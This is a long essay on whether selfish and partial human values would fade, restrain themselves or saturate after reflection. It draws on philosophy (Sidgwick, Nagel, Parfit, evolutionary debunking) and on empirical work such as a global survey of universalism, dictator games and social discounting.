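# Selfish and partial human values: do they fade or saturate on reflection?

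## What does it mean for selfish and partial values to fade, restrain themselves or saturate?

Most people care more about themselves, their families and their communities than about strangers. Philosophers since antiquity have argued about whether this special concern is justified, which is a separate question from whether it would last. After thinking long and carefully about what they value, people might lose this special concern, keep it within limits, or find that it takes so little to satisfy that most of their resources go to other ends anyway.

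The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised all of these possibilities in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Many people, Carlsmith wrote, want pleasure, status and flourishing for themselves, and then also for their family and local community. One could suppose that such concern would "disappear or constrain itself on reflection", or that it would "saturate", so that in practice more impartial values took over. Carlsmith called assumptions of this kind convenient, but also substantive and empirical, meaning that they could turn out false. They are convenient because Carlsmith was asking whether humans with enormous power would want futures that other humans could accept, and self-concern is an obvious reason for doubt. If it went away by itself, much of the difficulty would go too. Carlsmith mentioned these hypotheses as an aside in an essay about how much small differences in values matter, and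 left them open.

### Selfish, partial and impartial

Selfish values are concern for one's own life, pleasure, status or survival for its own sake. A surgeon who guards her health only so that she can keep operating on other people is not selfish in this sense. Partial values are greater concern for particular people or groups because of one's relation to them, such as one's child or village. In *The ethics of partiality*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Lange (2022) counts special concern for oneself as a kind of partiality. It is still useful to distinguish selfish from partial values because they can conflict within one person. For example, a father who would die for his daughter shows a great deal of partiality and very little selfishness.

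Impartial values give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from a broader definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which a person is impartial toward a group, in some respect, when the person's actions are not influenced by which members gain or lose. The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children in caring for them, and among the job candidates in hiring, while favouring her own children over everyone else's. Impartial values, as meant here, are the case where the group includes everyone. Giving people's interests equal weight does not require giving everyone the same thing. A court that jailed every defendant for a year, guilty or innocent, would treat them all the same, but it would not treat them as equals.

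Lange's survey is about what people may or must do, which differs from what they would want after reflection, though the two are connected. Lange sets out four positions on partiality: nothing justifies it, morality only ever permits it, morality only ever requires it, or morality permits it in some cases and requires it in others. Lange thinks most people intuitively accept the last view. Someone who still accepted it after long reflection would regard favouring her child as partly a duty, and would have little reason to want to lose that concern.

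### Whose aim is it?

Carlsmith uses two egoists, Bob and Sally, to illustrate the problem. Each wants the same thing for themselves. If that thing is a long life, both could state their aim as "that I live long", but Bob's long life does nothing for Sally's aim. If they both needed medicine and there were only one dose, they would compete for it.

Philosophers call an aim like this agent-relative, because it refers back to the person who has it. "That my child thrives" is agent-relative, while "that children thrive" is agent-neutral. Thomas Nagel formalized this distinction for reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains it with the example of phoning a friend. On one principle, any person *p* has reason to promote any act *A* if *A* will make someone happy. This reason is agent-neutral, because a stranger's happiness would count just as well. On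 the other principle, *p* has reason to promote *A* if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy. This reason is agent-relative, because the condition refers to *p*. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, drew the distinction in a way that applies more directly to Bob and Sally. On his version, an agent-neutral moral theory gives everyone common aims, while an agent-relative one gives different people different aims.

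Agent-relative reasons include more than self-interest. Philip Pettit's examples include that an action is in one's own interest, that it would benefit one's children, and that one promised to do it. Some aims that sound partial are actually agent-neutral. For example, a man may want every child to have a parent who puts that child first. If he means it, he will give up an evening with his own daughter so that two other fathers can spend one with theirs.

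This makes "people would come to share the same values" ambiguous. Two egoists could accept all the same arguments and hold exactly the same theory, yet still want the medicine to go to different people.

### Reflection

Reflection means thinking through one's values with better information, more time and fewer errors. A person's idealized values are the ones they would hold after a specified process of reflection. If a woman leaves her savings to a nephew because she believes he is poor, she will change her will when she learns that he is rich, but her values will stay the same. It is harder to tell whether she would still care that he is *her* nephew after thinking about it for as long as she liked.

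Under that definition, a person's idealized values may depend on which process is specified. One process might include a year among the poorest people in the world, and another a year at home with a newborn. Both add information, but they may not lead the same person to the same values. Nobody has completed an idealized process, so all evidence about idealized values is extrapolated from shorter, messier ones, such as an afternoon's discussion or a change of mind in middle age.

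### One fortune, one child, many strangers

Imagine a woman called Anna who has fifty million dollars, a nine-year-old son, and a real though modest concern for strangers.

If Anna's partial concern disappears on reflection, the fact that the boy is her son stops counting for her. She may well go on raising him, because she knows what frightens him, he trusts her, and no one else is as well placed to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a line of argument from John Stuart Mill to Frank Jackson on which someone who aims only at the general good will usually do best by looking after a small circle of people. So ordinary parental care doesn't show whether partial concern remains. A good test has to remove the practical reasons, for example by having Anna choose anonymously between a treatment for her son and a slightly more effective treatment for a child abroad. If she picks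 the child abroad without having to overcome any pull toward her son, the concern has gone. If she has reflected as fully as anyone could ask, still picks her son and sees no mistake in it, the hypothesis is false of her.

Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* sketches a possible way for reflection to dissolve selfishness. An agent starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. After enough observations it cares only about itself. If an artificial agent of this design examined itself, it would freeze its current values, since doing so serves them. A human might instead regard the narrowing as an error and rewind it, and someone who rewound to before the first observation would no longer be selfish. A person might also keep the "irrational" arrangement because they value not becoming too alien.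 Dai did not say which of these a person should do. This is a toy model and not evidence about what people would choose, but it does show that two people could agree completely on how their self-concern arose and still disagree about the crux, which is whether that origin counts against it.

If Anna's partiality restrains itself, she loves her son exactly as before and would still save him first, but she accepts limits on what she may do for him. Nagel, in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), described each person as divided between a personal standpoint and an impersonal one. In a passage quoted in Cohen's 1993 review, also titled *Equality and Partiality*, Nagel treats attachment to one's own interests and projects as primary and holds that the impersonal standpoint restrains it in two ways. People recognise that what happens to everyone is equally important, and that each other person's point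 of view has a special importance for that person, as theirs has for them. Anna knows that other parents care about their children as she cares about her son, so she will not buy him a university place, and she votes for an inheritance tax that will cost him millions.

This case fits a distinction philosophers draw between first-order impartiality, which concerns everyday choices such as whom to spend the evening with, and second-order impartiality, which concerns the choice of rules for everyone. An impartial judge could approve a rule that lets all parents spend their evenings with their own children, even though it allows partiality in everyday choices. Anna's conduct would support the restraint hypothesis if she kept to a rule that hurt her son when she could have broken it unseen. It would count against the hypothesis if she backed limits only for other people's children, or only under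 threat of a penalty.

The restraint hypothesis is weak because it covers very different limits. Hardly anyone thinks a parent may do anything at all for a child, so a mild version is already true and tells us almost nothing. A limit counts as restraint whether it leaves Anna's son forty-nine million dollars or fifty thousand. Restraint may also fail in practice. Nagel wanted institutions to meet most of the demands of impartiality so that individuals could get on with their own lives, which works only if those individuals support the institutions. Cohen reports that Nagel himself thought democratic politics encourages people to treat public institutions as a means to private ends.

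A value saturates when spending more resources on it would add little or nothing, so those resources go to other aims instead. This requires only more money, not reflection or a change of heart. Anna's son has a house waiting for him, good doctors, and a trust fund he will never exhaust. The next million would do almost nothing for him but a great deal for strangers, whom she also cares about a little, so she gives it to them. The sign of saturation is that the share of her spending that goes to strangers rises as she gets richer, while her attitudes stay the same.

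If Anna kept finding new things to buy, that would count against saturation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether people in the future will aim at what is good, points out that self-interested wants can coherently go on without limit. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000. Others want goods that depend on rank, such as a grander art collection than a rival's, and the rival can always buy another painting. Parents can have such wants too, as Anna would if she wanted her son to be ahead of other people's sons. Saturation also leads to impartial spending only if the person has some impartial values. If Anna had cared nothing for strangers, she might have spent the surplus on racehorses.

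Even if Anna's selfish and partial values saturate completely, her impartial values dominate only how she spends her budget. If she had to give a single dose of medicine either to her son or to a hundred strangers, she might still give it to her son without hesitating.

A society could also grow less selfish through selection, without anyone in it changing their values. Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that influence drifts over time toward patient people. Patient investors end up with more wealth, and people who care about the distant future may have more children as a way to shape it. He expected preferences about "what happens to me" to eventually die off and be replaced by preferences about society in the long run. If strangers received a growing share of the world's wealth over several generations, selection would explain the trend as well as reflection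 would.

### Judgement, motivation and behaviour

Suppose that after a year of reading, Anna says a stranger's child matters as much as her own. Her moral judgement has changed, but we don't yet know whether her motivations have changed or whether she will act differently.

The three usually occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the ordinary pattern with a person who thinks it right to keep a promise and feels moved to keep it. If she comes to think that helping a stranger in need matters more, she will ordinarily stop feeling moved to keep the promise and feel moved to help instead. Philosophers disagree about why. Followers of David Hume hold that a belief never moves anyone without a desire, while their opponents hold that a moral belief can move a person directly or can produce the desire it needs. Neither side says how strong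 the resulting motive is, and the pattern could hold even if the motive were very weak. The pattern also has exceptions. People suffer from weakness of will, and philosophers argue about the "amoralist", who seems to make sincere moral judgements and not care about them at all.

Forethought illustrates the gap with a birthday present. Suppose you want to buy one for your partner, but you strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest ethical thought you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. Plenty of people would still buy the present, and they could do so while accepting the prediction. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the gap remains on either of the main theories of moral motivation. If moral judgements necessarily motivate, people have a reason to avoid arguments that might lead them to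 a demanding conclusion. If they don't, people can accept the conclusion and carry on as before, as many do about giving to charity.

Behaviour can also change without a change in values. Anna might give a million dollars to a hospital abroad because of a tax deduction, or because a friend asked her in front of other guests.

These distinctions affect what counts as evidence for each hypothesis. Disappearance requires Anna's pull toward her son to weaken, whatever she says about the equal worth of children. Restraint requires a judgement that she acts on while the pull remains. Saturation concerns where her money goes, and her judgements and motives can stay as they were. A survey in which people agree that all lives matter equally is therefore weak evidence of disappearance, since every respondent might still leave everything to their children. Donation records show what people give but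 not why. The same large gift to strangers could come from a woman whose special love for her son has faded, from one who accepts a limit on it, or from one whose son already has all he can use. The three would act differently if the fortune shrank. With only enough left for one child's medical care, the first would spend it wherever it did the most good, the second would look after her son as far as her rule allowed, and the third would stop giving to strangers.

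## How partial are people, and how much does it vary?

Economists and psychologists have measured how much weight people give to themselves, their families and strangers. The results bear on whether partial concern could fade, because circumstances are more likely to be able to change a trait that already varies widely between people.

### Why people favour their kin

The standard evolutionary explanation starts from the fact that relatives share genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour a gene for self-sacrifice when *rB* > *C*. *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited a copy of the same gene from a common ancestor. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2 and first cousins an *r* of 1/8.

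Suppose a woman can help a relative raise three more children by having one fewer herself. If the relative is her sister, *rB* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she gives up, so selection favours helping. If the relative is her cousin, *rB* is only 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, so selection works against helping. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children for selection to favour it.

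People care for kin because of evolved feelings, not because they calculate Hamilton's rule. Those feelings respond to cues such as having raised a child or grown up in the same house. Adoptive parents, for example, love children who share no recent ancestor with them. Knowing how a trait evolved in past environments does not tell us how it will respond to new ones. Human height depends heavily on genes, yet average height rose in many countries during the twentieth century as people ate better. People also knowingly act against what selection favoured, for instance when they use contraception. So Hamilton's rule gives a reason to expect special concern for kin nearly everywhere, but it leaves open how strong that concern must be.

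### Dividing $1,000 between other people

The broadest evidence on partiality comes from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), which used questions added to the 2020 Gallup World Poll. About 64,000 people answered them, in 60 countries that hold 85% of the world's population. Interviewers, mostly by telephone, asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000 and had to divide all of it between someone close to them and a random stranger from their country, both with the same standard of living. Each respondent answered for two of five kinds of close person: a family member, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion, or someone of the same ethnic background. A last question asked them to divide the money between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world. The researchers converted the sums into local currency and scaled them to national income.

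Respondents could not keep any of the money, so their answers measure partiality, not selfishness. Someone who never gives money away could still split every imaginary sum equally and count as a perfect universalist, the researchers' term for someone who gives a stranger as much as a friend. In the researchers' model, a respondent gives weight *a* to the close person's welfare and weight *b* to the stranger's, and thinks each doubling of someone's money does that person the same amount of good. The best share for the close person is then *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the respondent became twice as generous to everyone, both weights would double and the share would stay the same. On average, respondents gave about 63% to the closer person, which in this model means weighting that person's welfare about 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger's.

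That average is mild, and people varied widely around it. About 26% of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave strangers at most 20% of it. People favoured family most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. Hamilton's rule alone cannot explain the preference for friends, since most friends are not relatives. Biologists usually explain friendship by the benefits of returning favours.

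Cappelen and colleagues also asked a random half of the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. This lowered the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Apparently most people who favour their families believe that they should, or at least that they may. To remove their partiality, reflection would therefore have to change their moral views, not just get them to live up to the ones they already have.

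The average share given to the stranger ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Despite this range, country accounts for only 8.4% of the variation between individuals. Most of the rest is between people in the same country, although some must be measurement error. Age and sex made small differences. Women gave strangers 2.1 points more than men, and people older than their country's median age gave 1.9 points less than younger people.

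### How far to trust the survey

The money was imaginary, so the answers may not predict how people behave. In earlier American studies, though, people's answers to similar questions matched the choices they made with real money, and universalists gave less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. The global data show a modest link between answers and reported behaviour. People who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave the stranger nothing.

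Some respondents seem to have misunderstood the task. In 11% of decisions they gave the stranger more than the close person, and among the respondents who did this, those who gave strangers the most were the least likely to report having helped one. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers were the opposite of what respondents intended, and reversed them for the 6.8% of respondents who consistently gave the stranger more. Nearly all of their results hold without this correction.

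The share of perfect universalists may also be too high. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people to divide money between themselves and someone else, and found that answers clustered more tightly around the equal split when the money was hypothetical. Unlike the survey's respondents, these participants had something to lose, so the result may not carry over. But it does show that people can find it easier to say they would split money evenly than to do it.

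Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, object to the wording of this kind of question. They mainly criticize an earlier American survey, which told people to assume that both recipients had the same income. The same income buys far more in Uganda than in the United States, and people with the same income can have different savings or debts. An American might give more to the American recipient just to leave both people equally well off, and a researcher would then mistake a concern for equality for partiality. The global survey avoids much of this problem because its respondents heard "the same standard of living", which is close to the wording Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne recommend. They would also specify a similar social standing, since a standard of living that is modest in Norway would make someone rich in Uganda.

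Another of their objections, that a "random stranger" may belong to the respondent's own group, applies fully to the global survey. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so an American Christian who divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American is probably dividing it between two Christians. An equal split is then weak evidence of universalism, and the survey will overstate how universalist people are. The problem is worst for religion and ethnicity, and hardly arises for family and friends, where favouritism was also strongest. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne accept that better wording might leave the results unchanged.

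### Kinship and democracy

Some economists and anthropologists think that partiality follows from how people make a living. Learning to put relatives first helps a child who will farm, trade and marry within an extended family, but people who deal mostly with strangers do better by treating them fairly. Cappelen and colleagues found correlations that fit this idea. Among countries at the same level of income, people were less universalist where their ancestors lived in tight extended families (a correlation of −0.42), where more people marry their cousins (−0.44), and where their ancestors relied on irrigation (−0.38), which requires close cooperation with neighbours. Without the adjustment for income, the correlation for tight families shrinks to −0.18, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

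These figures cover only 60 countries, too few to establish what causes what. But if the theory is right, partiality could weaken over a few generations because people move to cities and work with strangers, even if nobody thinks harder about ethics.

The evidence on democracy is somewhat stronger because it includes comparisons within countries. Countries became democracies at different times, so the young have spent a larger share of their lives under democracy than the old in some countries, and a smaller share in others. Holding age and country fixed, Cappelen and colleagues found that each extra point of lifetime democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with the stranger getting 0.38 percentage points more. The stranger would get nearly 4 points more from someone who had spent their whole life in a full democracy than from someone who had spent it in a full autocracy, which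 is about a fifth of the gap between China and Ethiopia. This is the only major result that depends on reversing the confused answers, and it is not statistically significant in the raw data.

They also compared 2,741 migrants who lived in the same country but came from different ones. Those from more democratic countries were more even-handed between people close to them and strangers in the same country, but not clearly more even-handed between compatriots and foreigners. If democracy does widen people's concern, it may do so mostly within their own country. Someone who treats all compatriots alike but puts them ahead of foreigners is still partial to a group, though a much larger one.

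### When people can keep the money

One way to measure selfishness is the dictator game, in which one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep it all. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined 129 papers covering more than 41,000 individual decisions and found that players gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally, and 5% gave away everything. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, pooled data on 15,016 people and found that women gave about 4 percentage points more than men, a small difference compared with the spread among individuals.

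These figures probably make people look more generous than they are in daily life. The money is usually a small windfall, and a student who gives away three of ten dollars she did not earn might be less willing to share her savings. Giving also depends on the options available. When Zhang and Ortmann re-ran Engel's analysis in 2014, they confirmed most of it but found that people gave significantly less if the rules also allowed them to take money from the other player. At least some of the giving seems to come from a wish to avoid the meanest option.

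The dictator game usually pairs people with strangers. Social discounting studies measure how generosity changes with closeness. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to someone they barely recognise at number 100. They then choose, for example, between $125 for themselves and $75 each for themselves and person 20. Someone who takes the second option has given up $50 so that person 20 can have $75. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that the amount people will give up falls along a hyperbola, which drops steeply at first and then flattens:

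*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount a person will give up for someone at position *N* on the list, *V* is the starting value before any discounting, and *k* is how fast that amount falls as *N* rises. For example, if *V* is $80 and *k* is 0.05, the person will give up about $76 for their closest friend, $40 for person 20 and $13 for person 100. A person with a *k* of zero would give up the same amount for everyone. They would be impartial among other people, though they could still be selfish if *V* were low.

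Some people seem to care more about the person closest to them than about themselves. They would rather have $75 go to that person than take $80 for themselves. This is odd, since they could take the $80 and hand it over. Perhaps they did not trust themselves to do so, or wanted to show how close the relationship was. But *Social discounting of pain* reports the same preference when the choice is about who suffers a painful experience, which nobody can hand over afterwards.

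### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Kruti Vekaria, Abigail Marsh and colleagues gave the social discounting task to 21 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 39 who had not. Georgetown University (2017) reported that the donors would sacrifice as much for the 100th person on their list as the average person would for the 20th. The two groups did not differ in how distant they felt from other people, but the donors cared more about what happened to strangers.

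The money in that study was imaginary, and the donors presumably knew why psychologists were interested in them. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the task with 59 donors and 71 other people, and paid out a tenth of the amounts in one randomly chosen decision. The donors were again more generous. Participants also divided money between two other people, for instance choosing between $145 for their closest friend and $150 split equally between that friend and person 50. Donors gave more to the distant person in 26 of 28 comparisons. They were therefore less partial as well as less selfish, and the people closest to them did not report significantly worse relationships.

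Moral argument does not seem to have made the donors this way. Their agreement with statements in favour of impartial helping did not predict how they divided money between other people, but their generosity with their own money did. However, 59 people who are all unusually altruistic make a poor sample for finding a link between moral views and how people divide money.

The pattern also appears in people other than those who give kidneys to strangers. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, compared 217 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others with 58 who had not. Aid workers, liver donors and kidney donors discounted less than the comparison group, whether the kidney donors gave to a stranger or to someone they had chosen. Marrow donors and people who had won medals for heroic rescues did not clearly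 differ from the comparison group.

People can evidently value strangers nearly as much as their friends and still have good friendships. But the researchers sought out people who were already like this, so we cannot infer from their results whether an ordinary person would become this impartial after long reflection.

### Does concern widen as people's needs are met?

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano suggested that people's preferences "somewhat reliably drift in the direction of more universal concern" as their basic needs are met and they take more considerations into account. Christiano said this impression rang true, but warned that it came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

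The global survey gives little support to the idea that meeting people's basic needs widens their concern. Cappelen and colleagues found that richer countries are slightly less universalist, with a correlation of −0.24 between universalism and income per person. The four most universalist countries were Ethiopia, Zambia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, while Germany, France and Japan were in the lower half. The negative correlation comes entirely from choices between close people and strangers in the same country (−0.43). For choices between compatriots and foreigners, the correlation with national income was close to zero (−0.01). Within countries, richer people were also a little less universalist.

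One result does fit Christiano's view. People whose country had been richer during their lifetime gave more to foreigners, by about 1.8 percentage points for each doubling of lifetime national income, after adjusting for age, country and experience of democracy. But the estimate is imprecise, and it stops being statistically significant after further adjustment for factors such as education and personal income. Lifetime national income had no such link with how people treated strangers in their own country.

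The evidence for the part about considerations is mixed. If education exposes people to more arguments, graduates should be more universalist than other people. Graduates are more universalist in rich Western countries, where Christiano's academics and intellectuals presumably live, but less universalist than other people in poor and middle-income countries. Someone at a Western university could therefore easily notice the drift toward universalism and wrongly assume that it holds for people in general.

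None of this refutes Christiano, because a survey taken once cannot show drift over time. Ethiopia differs from Germany in much more than income, and Ethiopians might become more universalist still as they grow richer. Younger people were more universalist than older ones in almost every country, which could mean that each generation cares more widely than the last. It could equally mean that people become more partial as they age and have families, which would count against the idea that more time to think makes people impartial. The survey also cannot detect saturation, since respondents had to assume that the close person was no better off than the stranger.

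The historical record seems more favorable to Christiano. Over the past few centuries, many societies abolished slavery, extended civil rights and gave women the vote. The philosopher Peter Singer described concern as a circle that expands from family and tribe to all of humanity. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept much of this record but doubt that anyone can extrapolate from it. One reason is that modern people will naturally approve of the trend, because it produced their own values. This weakens the case for calling the trend progress, but it doesn't challenge the trend's direction, which was the subject of Christiano's remark.

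Their doubts about why liberal values spread matter more here. The spread may have been an accident of which countries industrialised first and who won the Second World War. It may have happened because such values suited industrial economies, in which case it could stop or reverse once AI makes human labour worthless. Or societies may have conformed to one another to trade and avoid war. Forethought's example of pressure changing beliefs is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pressed it to and its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Government pressure explains this change in values much better than satisfied needs and reflection do.

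Some movements have also narrowed people's concern. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points to the Crusades, Nazism and Maoism, which all spread fast, and argues that such movements do best when people are afraid. Ultra-nationalists can also care about the long run, which weakens Christiano's separate argument that influence will pass to patient people who do. In one of Crawford's illustrative models, people who care about the distant future and share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population and spread faster than the short-sighted majority. A fanatical group starts at 0.2% and spreads faster still. The first group grows to just over 20%, then declines as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford does not expect any group to keep such an advantage forever, and the model shows only that selection for patience need not favour people who care about everyone.

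Finally, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many past victories came because excluded people fought for them, by striking, protesting and persuading. This process widens concern only to those who can take part in it. Chickens cannot, and their treatment got worse while concern for other humans grew. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

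## Does philosophical argument show self-concern to be a mistake?

Most people who favour themselves and their families believe that they are entitled to. If that belief rested on an error that anyone could find by thinking carefully, we would have good reason to expect self-concern to fade on reflection. Philosophers have looked for such an error for at least 150 years. Their usual target is rational egoism, the view that a person has reason to pursue only their own good. Hardly anyone believes this, but some of the arguments against it, if they succeed, also count against ordinary self-concern, because they show that "it's mine" is never a reason to care more about something.

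### Sidgwick's dualism

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick wanted to prove that everyone should aim at the happiness of all. The proof in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, a book of 1874, begins with something that an egoist might say. Applied to Bob, who wants only his own happiness, it goes like this:

1. Bob's happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not just for Bob.
2. From that point of view, Bob's happiness matters no more than the equal happiness of anyone else.
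3. A reasonable person aims at what is good from that point of view.
4. Therefore Bob should aim at everyone's happiness.

Sidgwick saw that Bob can avoid the proof by rejecting its first line and claiming only that his own happiness is what *he* ought to aim at. He thought this was reasonable. Common sense treats the difference between one person and another as "real and fundamental", and each of us is concerned with the quality of our own life in a way that we are not with that of other people's lives. Sidgwick could find no proof that a person's ultimate aims should ignore this difference.

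Sidgwick ended up with two convictions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* quotes from an 1889 essay. One was that he ought to give up some of his own happiness whenever others would gain more than he lost. The other was that it would be irrational to give up any of his own happiness unless he eventually got an equal amount back. Both seemed as certain as introspection could make them, and neither refuted the other. Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason. In the first edition of his book, he concluded that it reduced the "Cosmos" of duty to chaos.

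The two convictions conflict less often than one might expect. Sidgwick thought that most people would be happier if they cared more about others, and that no imprudence was more flagrant than ordinary selfishness. A thoughtful egoist would therefore try to become more sympathetic. But a soldier who can save his company only by dying still has to choose between his own good and theirs. A God who rewarded such sacrifices after death would remove the conflict. Sidgwick, who had lost his orthodox faith, spent years in psychical research looking for evidence that people survive death.

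Later philosophers tried to remove the conflict without God. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that the idea of one's "own good" makes no sense, but J. L. Mackie replied that this assumes what the egoist denies. Derek Parfit's answer was more persuasive. Sidgwick had treated the two convictions as commands with equal authority, but reasons can differ in strength, and they can permit an act without requiring it. Parfit held that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for ourselves or people close to us, we often have good enough reason to do either. For example, Bob may spend his Saturday at the beach or at a food bank. But if he could save a thousand lives by losing a finger, the impartial reasons would be far stronger. Parfit's view removes the conflict without making self-concern a mistake. A person who accepted this view after long reflection could go on favouring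 herself within limits.

### Are other people equally real?

Thomas Nagel tried to show that egoists do not fully believe in other people. *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) begins with prudence. A woman who will be in Rome in six weeks will have a reason to speak Italian then, so she has a reason to start learning it now. If she agreed that she was going but saw no reason to do anything yet, she would be treating her future as less real than her present. Nagel thought that egoists make a similar mistake about people. In simplified form, his argument is:

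1. I am one person among others who are equally real.
2. I can therefore describe my situation impersonally, as that of one person among many, without leaving out anything that affects what there is reason to do.
3. When I judge that I have a reason to stop my pain, I accept a justification for wanting it to stop.
4. I must accept the same justification when I describe the person in pain impersonally, without mentioning that it is me.
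5. That justification applies to anyone's pain. Therefore everyone's pain gives me a reason to want it to stop.

If Nagel is right, Bob cannot keep "because the pain is mine" as a reason once he describes himself impersonally, unless he treats his own mind as the only real one (solipsism).

Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, recounts how Nicholas Sturgeon gave a damaging critique of Nagel's argument in 1974 and Nagel abandoned it. One weak point is the claim that an impersonal description leaves out nothing that matters. Bob can accept that Sally is as real as he is, that her toothache hurts as much as his would, and that she has as much reason to see a dentist. He applies to everyone the principle that each person has a reason to stop their own pain. He can even agree, looking at himself from the outside, that Bob has a reason to stop Bob's pain. He denies only that this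 judgement should move him until he adds the fact that he is Bob. Nagel would have to show that this denial means Bob doubts Sally's reality, but it may only mean that he doesn't care about her.

Thomas tries to revive the argument by imagining an observer who knows every fact about every mind and controls what everyone does. The observer knows what it is like to be person A and person B, including each one's sense of being himself and nobody else, and has no reason to make A put A's interests above B's. The observer then jumps into A's mind. Since the observer already knew that A feels like A, Thomas concludes that the observer has learned nothing, though being A might seem an important discovery, and so has no new reason to favour A.

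A 1979 example from David Lewis suggests otherwise. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world. Such knowledge matters in ordinary life too. A man who hears that a certain house is on fire may not run until he realises that it is his. Thomas's argument requires this kind of knowledge to be empty. These examples show that it is not, though they do not show that being A justifies caring more about A.

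Rachels (2002) examined several other arguments from Nagel's work. One is that, on introspection, a person in pain seems to have a reason to end it that doesn't depend on the pain being theirs. Rachels concluded that all but one of the arguments fail completely, and agreed with Sidgwick that egoism is resilient.

### From times to persons

Egoists usually care about their whole lives. Bob will accept an hour of pain at the dentist today to avoid a week of it next year, because he thinks his pain matters as much whenever it comes. But he doesn't give other people's pain the same weight as his own. Sidgwick noticed that if we may ask why someone should sacrifice his own happiness for another person's, we may also ask why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Sidgwick did not press the point, because on the common-sense view no one needs a reason to look after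 himself.

Parfit did press it, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared the egoist with two rivals. An impartial person cares about pain no matter who feels it or when. A follower of the present-aim theory believes that what people have reason to do depends on what they care about now, so that someone who is indifferent to their own old age may have no reason to save for it. Parfit argued that Bob's position between these two is unstable:

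1. Bob holds that he has a reason to avoid his own pain next year, but no reason to prevent Sally's.
2. If he says that pain is no less bad for coming at another time, the impartial person can add that it is no less bad for happening to someone else.
3. If he dismisses Sally's pain because he will not feel it, the follower of the present-aim theory can dismiss next year's pain because Bob does not feel it now.
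4. Therefore whatever Bob says to defend one half of his view can help an opponent attack the other half.

Bob's best reply is that moving a benefit to a later time is importantly different from moving it to another person. If he suffers today so that he can benefit next year, he is compensated for his suffering, but nothing compensates him if he suffers so that Sally can benefit. Sidgwick called this difference fundamental. The strength of the reply depends on what makes the man who benefits next year Bob, and Parfit went on to argue that there is much less to personal identity than people suppose.

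Even if the argument works, it leaves Bob a choice between caring about everyone and relying on what he cares about now. If he now cares mostly about himself, he can take the second option and stay selfish, losing only his grounds for saying that he must look after his old age. Parfit used the present-aim theory largely to show that egoists cannot call unselfish people irrational. A woman who knowingly ruins her health to finish a great novel may be acting perfectly rationally, but it does not follow that she would have been irrational to look after herself.

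### Does evolution discredit egoism?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued against egoism by appealing to its origins, a method called evolutionary debunking. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the method with an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for holding it.

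Evolution may have worked like that pill. Charles Darwin suggested that if humans had evolved to live like bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has shaped our values so heavily, and with so little connection to moral truth, that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched moral facts that exist independently of us.

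De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to turn this argument against egoism alone and so resolve Sidgwick's dualism:

1. A moral belief loses its justification if people hold it because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not it was true.
2. This is why people believe that they should put themselves and their relatives first.
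3. It cannot be why some people believe that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on that belief would have left their ancestors with fewer descendants.
4. The best remaining explanation of the impartial belief is that people grasped its truth by reasoning.
5. Therefore evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence.

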